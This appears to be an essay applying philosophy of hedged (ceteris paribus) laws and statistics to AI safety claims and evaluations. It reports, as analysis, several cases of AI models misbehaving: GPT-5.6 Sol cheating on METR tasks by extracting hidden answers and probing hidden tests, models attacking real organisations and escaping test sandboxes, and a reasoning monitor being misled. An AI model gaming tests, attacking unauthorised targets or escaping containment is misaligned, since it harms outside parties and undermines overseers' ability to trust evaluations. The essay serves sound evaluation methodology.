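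The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra that month, but it used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off and ran everything in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked Astra to attack, and the targets were outside its task.

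If the two models ran under the same settings, the comparison varied the model and kept the classifiers fixed. Nobody changed one model into the other, and Woodward doubts that we can speak of an intervention where changing one thing into another makes no sense, as with turning a raven into a kitten. But a customer can change which model runs on her computer, and the result suggests that this choice matters a great deal when the classifiers are off.

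She cannot infer from this result what the classifiers do. With them on, Astra's rate might fall almost to zero, or it might stay near 29 per cent, for instance if the classifiers mainly examine users' requests, since no user requested these attacks. She also cannot conclude that Astra is more dangerous than Sol when both have their classifiers on. Supporting the claim that Astra is safe "with its classifiers on" requires results from the same simulation with the classifiers running.

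Even both halves may not be enough when a claim has more than one condition. The developer in the first section said that its model does not give working attack code with the filter on and the internet cut off. Suppose that, in a new set of invented numbers, the model gives attack code in 14 per cent of attempts with neither measure in place, 14 per cent with only the internet cut off, and 1.5 per cent with the filter on, whether or not the internet is cut off. Then the filter accounts for the whole reduction, and customers who gave up internet access for safety got no further reduction in attack code. The developer could discover this only by testing all four combinations.

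Testing the measures one at a time can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a developer has two filters, and each alone would catch nearly every harmful request. If a tester switches off either one alone, the rate of harmful answers stays at 1 per cent because the other is still working. She might conclude that neither filter matters and recommend removing both, which would raise the rate to 14 per cent. Woodward set aside cases of this kind, in which either of two causes would have been enough. They are common in AI safety because developers install several safeguards so that one will work if another fails. To see what the two filters do, a tester has to switch off both at once.

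## Second dispute: can the condition be identified without looking at the outcome?

A tester can compare a model with its filter on and off because she knows the setting before the model answers. She can't make the same comparison for "used as intended" if nobody can say whether a use was intended until they see whether the model gave attack code. The second dispute is over how much people must settle about the condition before they see the outcome, and whether they have to settle it in words.

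Earman and Roberts want the content of a claim fixed "in advance of testing". They compare open-ended hedges to astrologers' defense of the claim that, ceteris paribus, a person's time of birth determines her character. When somebody's character doesn't fit, the astrologers reply that only qualified practitioners know when the link holds. Earman and Roberts grant, for the sake of argument, that nobody can state every rule for using a word like "red". But someone who says an apple is red still makes a claim with no escape clause. If the apple turns out to be green, she can't save the claim by saying she didn't mean painted apples.

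Lange thinks trained judgement is enough to identify the condition, provided people don't have to check the outcome first. They needn't agree at once. An explanation that settles one case may not settle the next, so they will have to keep explaining their terms. Lange considers this normal for any claim, whether or not it is hedged.

Pietroski and Rey let people identify an exception afterwards, as long as whatever explains it also explains something else. Their test can excuse cases that Lange's would not. The law of definite proportions has a hedge that covers compounds like ruby, but Lange says it does not cover differences that arise because isotopes, forms of the same element, differ in mass. In heavy water, for example, the hydrogen atoms are about twice as heavy as ordinary ones, so hydrogen makes up a larger share of the mass. Pietroski and Rey could excuse this case, because the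 heavier hydrogen also explains why heavy water freezes at nearly 4°C. On Lange's view, a developer may know exactly why its model gave attack code and still be unable to count the case as an exception.

### Three vague conditions

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no attack code when "used as intended", and a customer gets some. Earman and Roberts would look for a statement, made before the failure, that settles whether her use was intended. Without one, they would say that the developer had not yet claimed anything definite. Lange would accept a few examples of intended and unintended uses, if people who know the product could use them to tell which kind her request was without seeing the model's answer. Pietroski and Rey would allow the developer to look for an explanation after the failure.

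"Absent misuse" is harder to apply because it depends on what the customer was trying to do, which the developer usually has to guess from her requests. If the only sign of misuse is that she asked for attack code, the claim means only that the model doesn't give attack code to people who don't ask for it. A model could fail to meet even that standard, so the claim has some content, but anyone worried about attackers wants to know what the model does when people do ask. Earman and Roberts would replace the phrase with a list of forbidden acts. Lange's trained judges might recognise misuse from earlier in the conversation, for instance if the customer had asked how to hide her location from the police. This would probably satisfy Pietroski and Rey too, because a plan to break into a computer explains both requests.

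People can use the phrase "properly elicited" to dismiss results in either direction. A developer might claim that its model, properly elicited, cannot write a working exploit. If an outside team then gets the model to write one, the developer may object that the team's prompt contained most of the answer. If the team fails, a critic may object that it didn't try hard enough. Earman and Roberts would ask for the permitted tools, time and prompts to be stated in advance. Lange would rely on experienced testers, who can often see that a prompt gives away the answer without knowing whether the model succeeded. Pietroski and Rey would want the prompt to explain something besides the success, such as why the exploit repeats a spelling mistake from the prompt.

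Testers have to look at some outcomes, because they find good prompts by trying many and keeping the ones that work. But to reject a high score, they need evidence from the prompt or the record of the run.

### An excuse in slow motion

In an invented example, the owner of an online shop pastes 60 pages of error messages into the model and asks why her customers can't log in. The model finds a flaw in the login software and, without being asked, writes working code to exploit it. The model's developer reads the conversation, notices how long the prompt was, and replies that it never intended customers to paste in 60 pages. It still claims that the model, used as intended, does not give attack code.

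The length of the prompt may well explain something else, such as why the answer took a minute to appear. If it also explains the attack code, the developer passes Pietroski and Rey's test. But every prompt is unusual in some respect, so a developer that can choose the feature after the failure will always find an unusual one. Her prompt may also have been the only one that day about garden furniture, or the only one to contain the word "timeout" 400 times.

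The developer would have a good case if its user guide had already told customers to paste in no more than 20 pages. If the guide said only "reasonable length", the developer could mix the shop owner's prompt with 200 others, remove the answers, and ask two people who know the product to judge separately which prompts were of reasonable length. If they agreed on nearly all the prompts and both judged hers unreasonable, the phrase had some content before the failure. If they agreed no more often than chance, it had very little.

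It should also check whether length makes a difference. It can cut the error messages to two pages, keep the part that reveals the flaw, and see whether the model still writes the code. It can also compare the failure rates of long and shorter prompts. Suppose that 2,000 of last month's 10,000 prompts were over 20 pages long, and that 12 of the 10,000 produced attack code. If nine of the 12 were long prompts, the failure rate was 0.45 per cent for long prompts and about 0.04 per cent for the rest. If only two were long, the rates were 0.1 per cent and 0.125 per cent, and length does not explain the failures.

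A developer that excludes long prompts must also exclude the harmless answers to them. In the first case, this leaves three failures in 8,000 prompts, and the claim now excludes a fifth of what customers do. The developer would be cheating if it removed only the nine failures and kept the other 1,991 long prompts as evidence of safety.

If prompt length turns out to matter but nobody had mentioned it before, the developer can now claim that the model gives no attack code in reply to prompts of up to 20 pages. It should test this claim on new prompts, because it used the old ones to choose the limit. An explanation found afterwards can therefore lead to a better claim, even if the old one still fails.

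### How a scoring rule changed METR's result

In June 2026, METR published an attempt to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the treatment of exceptions changed the estimate more than twentyfold (METR 2026). METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*).

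Sol often cheated. By cheating, METR means improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software. The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs:

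| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The last is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

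Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if we discard the cheating runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so this task lies beyond the horizon under the first two rules and within it under the third.

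The rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes a task by permitted means, but it may underrate a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets its work accepted, which would interest someone worried about a model that deceives its examiners. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them.

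METR was not making an excuse, because it already had a standard rule and didn't choose one to suit Sol. Even without knowing the final score, a reader of the record can see that a model extracted hidden source code. The rule's weakness is that undetected cheating counts as success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using different wording might have found less cheating.

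Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only the third figure would have thought Sol was far ahead of both. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Because METR published all three estimates, readers could see that the test could not settle whether Sol was ahead.

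### Tests with an open internet connection

A tester may also be wrong about whether a condition holds, even when the condition is definite. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes hacking exercises in which a model has to find a secret piece of text on another machine. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models. The prompt stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had an open connection, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its partner in these tests, knew about it.

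Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

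Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- If a test is isolated from the internet, it harms nobody outside.
- This test was isolated from the internet.

If both claims had been true, nobody outside would have been harmed. The second was false because the machines had an open connection. Anthropic did not have to infer this from the harm, since an engineer could have discovered the connection before any model ran. The first claim is about isolated tests, so what happened in tests with an open connection does not refute it. Anthropic later said it believed isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is plausible, since the models reached their victims over that connection.

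The first claim looks less secure after the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Claude used a path that was already open. If "isolated" means that engineers have closed every connection they know of, OpenAI's test was isolated and still caused harm, so the claim is false. If it means that the model has no way out, the attack doesn't refute the claim, but an engineer can't confirm beforehand that the claim applies. Anyone who switched from the first meaning to the second after an escape would be protecting the claim from refutation, as the astrologers do.

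In September, Anthropic corrected its account. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic also corrected its account of what the models believed. In July, it had said, based on what Mythos 5 wrote while working, that the model mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. This made the incident look more like a fault in the set-up than in the model. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Researchers had rerun the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before.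 It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same method gave more support to the explanation for Opus 4.7, which had recognised the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still called its behaviour reckless, because it had hardly questioned the assumption. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

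### Remedies, and how far testers follow them

Writing the conditions down before testing makes it harder to change them quietly, but someone still has to check that they hold. The prompts in Anthropic's exercises stated a condition that was false. Anthropic said that validating every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For example, an engineer could try to reach an outside website from the test machine before starting the model. This would find an open connection, but not a flaw that nobody knows about.

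A search for harm cannot replace such a check. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring about what the agents did but does not show that the evaluations were isolated, because an agent may leave an open connection unused. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same day, reports a check on the condition itself. Anthropic's monitors found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising any outside system. A search limited to outside victims would have missed them. Anthropic also built a classifier that stops a run if the model unexpectedly gets internet access, whether or not it has done damage.

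Testers could also publish how many failures they set aside. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, sees 40 failures and sets aside 30 as misuse. It could then report a failure rate of about 1 per cent. A reader who knows about the 30 can see that the rate is 4 per cent if none of them was misuse. She can then ask about those runs instead of having to accept or reject all of the developer's judgements together.

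Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported in October 2026 that there was no international standard for such evaluations. Companies and evaluators have instead made their own commitments, which cover parts of the three remedies. In September, Anthropic promised to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It also said it had set requirements for partners to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These measures could fix some conditions in advance and make sure that someone checks them, but neither commits Anthropic to counting the failures that testers set aside.

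Evaluators have gone further in disclosing the terms on which they work. METR stated in June that OpenAI had to approve its post on Sol, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review but had redacted nothing. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they could examine its reasoning but not check whether its tests had run under the stated conditions. METR has much wider access, including to transcripts and staff, for its investigation of the hacking incidents, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from its other work on Anthropic.

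Redactions raise the same question as exceptions, because someone can decide what to leave out after seeing what it shows. Punto Informatico describes an arrangement in which Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing and can ask it to remove only information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Anthropic had more freedom with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

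That table shows readers what evidence is missing, though they still can't judge that evidence themselves. METR could do something similar for test runs. Its post on Sol doesn't give the number of runs that involved cheating. A list of those runs by task and type of cheating would have shown readers which tasks made the three estimates differ so much.

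## Third dispute: does the condition hold where the claim is used?

If testers publish the conditions of their tests, a customer can check whether they match her own. Suppose the developer's filter prevents attack code, and anyone can see whether it is on. If nine customers in ten leave it off, the claim that the model gives no working attack code with the filter on may be true, clear and well tested, but it applies to only one customer in ten.

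Philosophers disagree about whether a claim is defective if its condition rarely holds where the claim is used. For Schurz and Spohn, a hedged law describes what happens normally or under normal conditions. Earman and Roberts constructed a strong sense of "ceteris paribus" that requires the right condition to hold in most intended applications. On the capacity accounts of Cartwright and Hüttemann, we can still learn about conditions that do occur from a claim about conditions that almost never do.

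### Common conditions and revealing ones

Earman and Roberts added the majority requirement so that people could rely on a hedged generalisation for predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spohn defines normal conditions as those that "normally, usually, mostly obtain" in the small region of space and time that we inhabit. The restriction to our region is sensible because a customer only needs to know how a model would behave in the settings people use, not in most of the settings anyone could devise.

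The best argument for the other side is that, when people study causes, a test condition can be useful partly because it is extreme. The encyclopedia repeats a 1961 example from Canfield and Lehrer, in which a thread breaks when it carries more weight than its tensile strength allows, unless a magnet neutralises the weight. A manufacturer loads cord to breaking point in tests, though nobody hanging a picture wants to do so, because a cord that breaks only at 50 kilograms can be trusted with 5.

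Alfred Marshall, who popularised "ceteris paribus" among economists, wrote that they study "one bit at a time" and combine the partial solutions at the end. Each partial solution describes a market with only a few forces, and no real market is like that. If a claim had to hold in most real markets to be informative, economists would have no reason to begin this way.

Earman and Roberts doubted that capacities could support such inferences. Cartwright also held that every real system is subject to some capacities that no theory can cover, even in principle. If so, they argued, any course of events is compatible with any set of claims about capacities, because one can always attribute an unexpected result to some factor peculiar to the case. They admitted they did not know how to assess her view of these extra factors and expected her to have an interesting reply.

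The strength of this objection depends on how large the extra factors are. Unknown influences on a picture cord rarely amount to 45 kilograms, so the manufacturer's test leaves a safe margin. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the unknown influences on a language model's refusals.

### What a claim rules out

To judge how much a claim loses when its condition is rare, we need a way to measure its content. Karl Popper held that a theory has more content about the world the more it rules out. "All planets move in circles" rules out less than "all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles", because it covers fewer bodies. "All planets move in ellipses" rules out even less, because a circle is one kind of ellipse. A developer can weaken its claim in the same two ways, by adding conditions or by describing the outcome more loosely, such as by promising only that the model gives no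 attack code that works on the first attempt.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, turned this idea into a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes theirs as the first detailed theory of the information that a piece of language carries. They imagined a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be any of four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The content of a sentence depends on which of the 64 it excludes. If we count the results that some simple sentences exclude, we can see what happens when we add conditions:

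| Sentence | Results excluded, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| b is young | 32 |
| If a is male, b is young | 16 |
| If a and c are both male, b is young | 8 |

The second sentence excludes only the results in which a is male and b is old. In general, "if C then not X" excludes only cases with both C and X. Adding a condition D narrows these to the cases that also have D, so an extra condition can never make a claim exclude more.

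A sentence that is true by logic alone excludes nothing, and a self-contradictory one excludes all 64 results. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a contradiction therefore has the greatest possible content, remarking that "it is too informative to be true". So a developer shouldn't aim only for as much content as possible. If the model sometimes gives attack code with the filter off, the unconditional claim has more content than the conditional one, but it is false.

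They also proved that "if i then j" has exactly as much content as j adds for someone who already knows i. So a customer who knows her filter is on learns as much from "if the filter is on, the model gives no attack code" as from "the model gives no attack code". If she knows the filter is off, she learns nothing from the conditional claim, because she has already ruled out every case it excludes.

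In the proof, "if" is the material conditional. Defenders of capacities can fairly object that the second customer may also want to know what would happen if she switched the filter on, and that she could learn this from a well-supported counterfactual.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory lets us give the 64 results different weights, and Popper thought any scale for comparing all statements would include something arbitrary. A customer can reasonably weight situations by how often she expects them to arise. If she expects the filter to be on in 2 per cent of uses, the claim can't exclude more than 2 per cent of what she thought might happen.

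### Specifications that pass for the wrong reason

Engineers who check computer chip designs routinely test for claims whose conditions never hold. They use a program called a model checker to determine whether every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a specification, such as "every request is eventually granted". If a mistake in the design means that no part of the chip can ever make a request, the design satisfies this specification because no request goes ungranted. Beatty and Bryant called this antecedent failure, since the antecedent, or "if" part, is never true.

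Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that 20 per cent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the chip's surroundings. The share can be much lower. Researchers who checked more than 200 requirements for ten components in Bosch's car projects found one vacuity, in one component. They showed that eight others had none, and their program couldn't handle the tenth.

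To detect a vacuous pass, an engineer replaces part of the specification and sees whether the verdict can change. For "if there is a request, it is eventually granted", she can make two replacements:

- She replaces "it is eventually granted" with something that is always false. The specification now amounts to "there is never a request". If it still passes, the original passed only because nobody made a request.
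- She replaces "there is a request" with something that is always true. The specification now amounts to "a grant always follows eventually". If it still passes, the chip issues grants whether or not anyone asks for them, so the condition makes no difference.

Kupferman and Vardi extended this method to a richer specification language. The engineer does not have to try every replacement, because in each case above she chose the one that made the specification hardest to satisfy. If the specification is satisfied with that replacement, it would be satisfied with any other.

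The second replacement detects the fault in the claim about the dark background, whose condition also makes no difference. So in this field "vacuous" covers both conditions that never hold and irrelevant ones.

Engineers don't treat every vacuous pass as a mistake. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues complain that people may wait a long time for a program to find vacuities that don't interest them. Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* proposes ranking these results, because users find some highly informative and others meaningless. Suppose a specification requires an alarm to sound whenever a model leaves its sandbox. If the model has no way out, the specification passes vacuously, and the engineer will be pleased. But she still hasn't learned whether the alarm works, which she will need to know if someone later opens a connection.

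The developer could make a similar check by counting the runs in its records that had the filter on and the internet cut off. If there were none, the records would be no evidence for its claim about such runs. This check is less thorough than a model checker's, because the records cover only what has happened so far. Finding a few such runs would not be enough either, because a claim whose condition holds in one run in a thousand is of little use to most customers, even though it is not vacuous in the engineers' sense.

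### How much a rare condition leaves open

We can calculate how far a conditional claim limits the overall rate of harm. Let C be the condition, such as the filter's being on, and let X be the harmful outcome. P(X) is the probability that a use ends in harm, and P(X|C) is the same probability among uses in which C holds. Every use either meets the condition or doesn't, so

P(X) = P(X|C)P(C) + P(X|not C)P(not C).

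The claim limits P(X|C) but not P(X|not C), which could be anything up to 1. If we assume the worst and put 1 in its place, we get

P(X) ≤ P(X|C)P(C) + P(not C).

Suppose the developer has shown that at most 1 per cent of uses with the filter on produce attack code, and assume that every use with the filter off could produce it. The limit for all uses is then 5.95 per cent if the filter is on in 95 per cent of uses (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.0595), and 98.02 per cent if it is on in 2 per cent (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.98 = 0.9802).

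| Share of uses in which C holds | Upper limit on harm in all uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 95% | 5.95% |
| 51% | 49.51% |
| 2% | 98.02% |

These are upper limits, so even in the last row the model might never give attack code to anyone. But the claim by itself rules out only that more than 98.02 per cent of uses end in harm, which nobody was likely to believe.

The third row shows that "most of the intended applications" is too weak a requirement for safety claims. A condition that holds in 51 per cent of uses satisfies Earman and Roberts's clause, but nearly half of all uses could still end in harm. If someone can tolerate harm in only one use in a thousand and knows nothing about what happens when the condition fails, they need the condition to hold in at least 99.9 per cent of uses. An economist who wants to predict prices can accept many more exceptions.

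An average over all uses may also hide the cases that matter most. If one request in a thousand comes from an attacker who has learned to switch the filter off, the overall rate of harm may be only 0.1 per cent even though she succeeds every time. She also seeks out settings in which the condition fails, and a developer that publishes the condition may help her find them. Against attackers, the better safeguard is Earman and Roberts's other requirement, that nobody should be able to produce exceptions on demand.

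### What a clean record supports

The developer could get its figure of 1 per cent by running 300 tests with the filter on and seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a higher failure rate, the chance of no failures would be less than 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. That is 1 per cent for 300 tests and 0.01 per cent for 30,000.

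The tests must be independent. If testers ran 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, they have in effect done 30 tests, and the limit is about 10 per cent. The rule also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If the 300 requests were a random sample of those that customers sent in March with the filter on, the limit covers requests of that kind. It covers April's requests only if customers keep asking for the same sorts of things, and it never covers requests sent with the filter off.

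More testing under the same condition can't make up for poor coverage. If the filter is on in 95 per cent of uses, then even if unlimited testing proved that no such use produces attack code, the limit for all uses would fall only from 5.95 to 5 per cent. If the developer instead persuaded customers to keep the filter on in 99 per cent of uses, the original 300 tests would give a limit of 1.99 per cent.

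The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model. Machine-learning theorists try to do without this assumption. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error rate on new examples, calculated from its error rate on the examples that trained it. They call the bound vacuous if it is no better than what we knew already, for instance if it allows an error rate of 100 per cent or more. One standard bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

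error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and k is the number of bits needed to describe the model in a code chosen before seeing those examples. A model with a longer description can memorise more of its training examples, so good results on them are weaker evidence that it will do well on others.

Suppose a model has a billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, and learned from a million examples. If we set δ at 0.05, the square-root term is about 53, so the bound limits the error rate to about 5,300 per cent. This is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Now suppose someone can compress the model to 100,000 bits, and the compressed version makes errors on 10 per cent of the training examples. The square-root term is then about 0.19, which gives a loose but informative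 limit of about 29 per cent on the error rate for new examples.

Researchers have obtained non-vacuous generalisation bounds for large language models by compressing the models heavily. Those bounds concern how well a model predicts text from the same source as its training text. So even a bound that is non-vacuous in the theorists' sense doesn't limit how often the model gives attack code to customers, whose requests come from a different source.

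### From the test to ordinary use

The first calculation counted every use outside the condition as harmful. Anyone who can justify a lower limit on harm in those uses can justify a much lower overall limit. If harm occurs in at most 10 per cent of uses with the filter off, then even when the filter is on in only 2 per cent of uses, the overall limit falls from 98.02 per cent to 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.0982, or just under 10 per cent. Defenders of capacities likewise need a reason to think that what happens under the test condition limits what happens elsewhere.

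For AI models, the most promising reason is that the test is harder than ordinary use, like the manufacturer's test of the cord. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model reached outside it in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios. Hardly any customer will recreate those conditions, so the majority requirement would make the figure nearly useless. But if ordinary tasks give the model less reason and less opportunity to reach outside its sandbox, it should do so in fewer than 3.1 per cent of them. We can make this argument without a law of composition, as long as we can rank the test as harder than ordinary use.

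A test scenario meant to be harder than ordinary use may not be, though. A heavier load is always a harder test of a cord because only the cord's strength matters, but a scenario that is harder for a model in one respect may be easier in another. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. Ordinary work may contain difficulties that the test left out, such as a task that runs for days. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed some failures that occurred in internal use.

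Some failures are also too rare for a test of ordinary size to find. The six break-ins in Anthropic's first review of its hacking exercises amount to about one in 23,500 runs. Someone who read 300 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing a break-in, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Four of the six involved the same model and the same company, so forecasting the next six from the overall rate would be a mistake.

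A developer can check how well its tests predict ordinary use by comparing the two for earlier models. Suppose that tests of its last three models gave rates of attack code of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and that random samples of customers' conversations later showed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 per cent. The tests underestimated the rate by a factor of three each time, so the developer could reasonably multiply the next model's test result by three. If the later rates had been 0.1, 2 and 0.4 per cent, the tests would have predicted ordinary use poorly. Even a constant ratio might not hold for the next model if it could do things that the earlier ones couldn't, or if customers began to use it for different work.

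### Novices in a biology laboratory

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. The success rate was 5.2 per cent with the models and 6.6 per cent without them.

The trial measured what people did in a laboratory, which a written test of a model's knowledge can't do, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. But the percentages represent only about four successes in one group and five in the other, so a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped novices succeed, but it can't rule out that they doubled the success rate.

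The condition "with mid-2025 models" does not hold for a model released in late 2026, so the trial's figures do not directly set an upper limit on what novices could do with that model. The trial supports claims about later models only where its results still apply. The internet-only group's result probably does, since the work has not become easier for people without a model. That result suggests that novices find the work very difficult, and that a model would have to help them a great deal before most of them succeeded.

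The lack of a visible benefit carries over to newer models much less well. If the older models had helped novices substantially, we could expect newer ones to help at least as much, unless developers had blocked such help. But we can't infer that newer models won't help because older ones didn't visibly do so, since a newer model may be able to give help that an older one could not. The graders in Anthropic's biology exercise thought that teams would have needed longer to match their results without Mythos 5.2 than without Opus 5.5, which is some reason to expect newer models to help more. However, the graders were judging reports, and a good report doesn't show that its writers could do the laboratory work.

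A regulator could therefore use the trial as evidence that the laboratory work is a serious obstacle for novices. To conclude that a 2026 model leaves that obstacle in place, she would need a trial in which novices used that model or one at least as capable, with enough participants to detect an increase that would worry her. If about 7 per cent succeed without a model, that trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.
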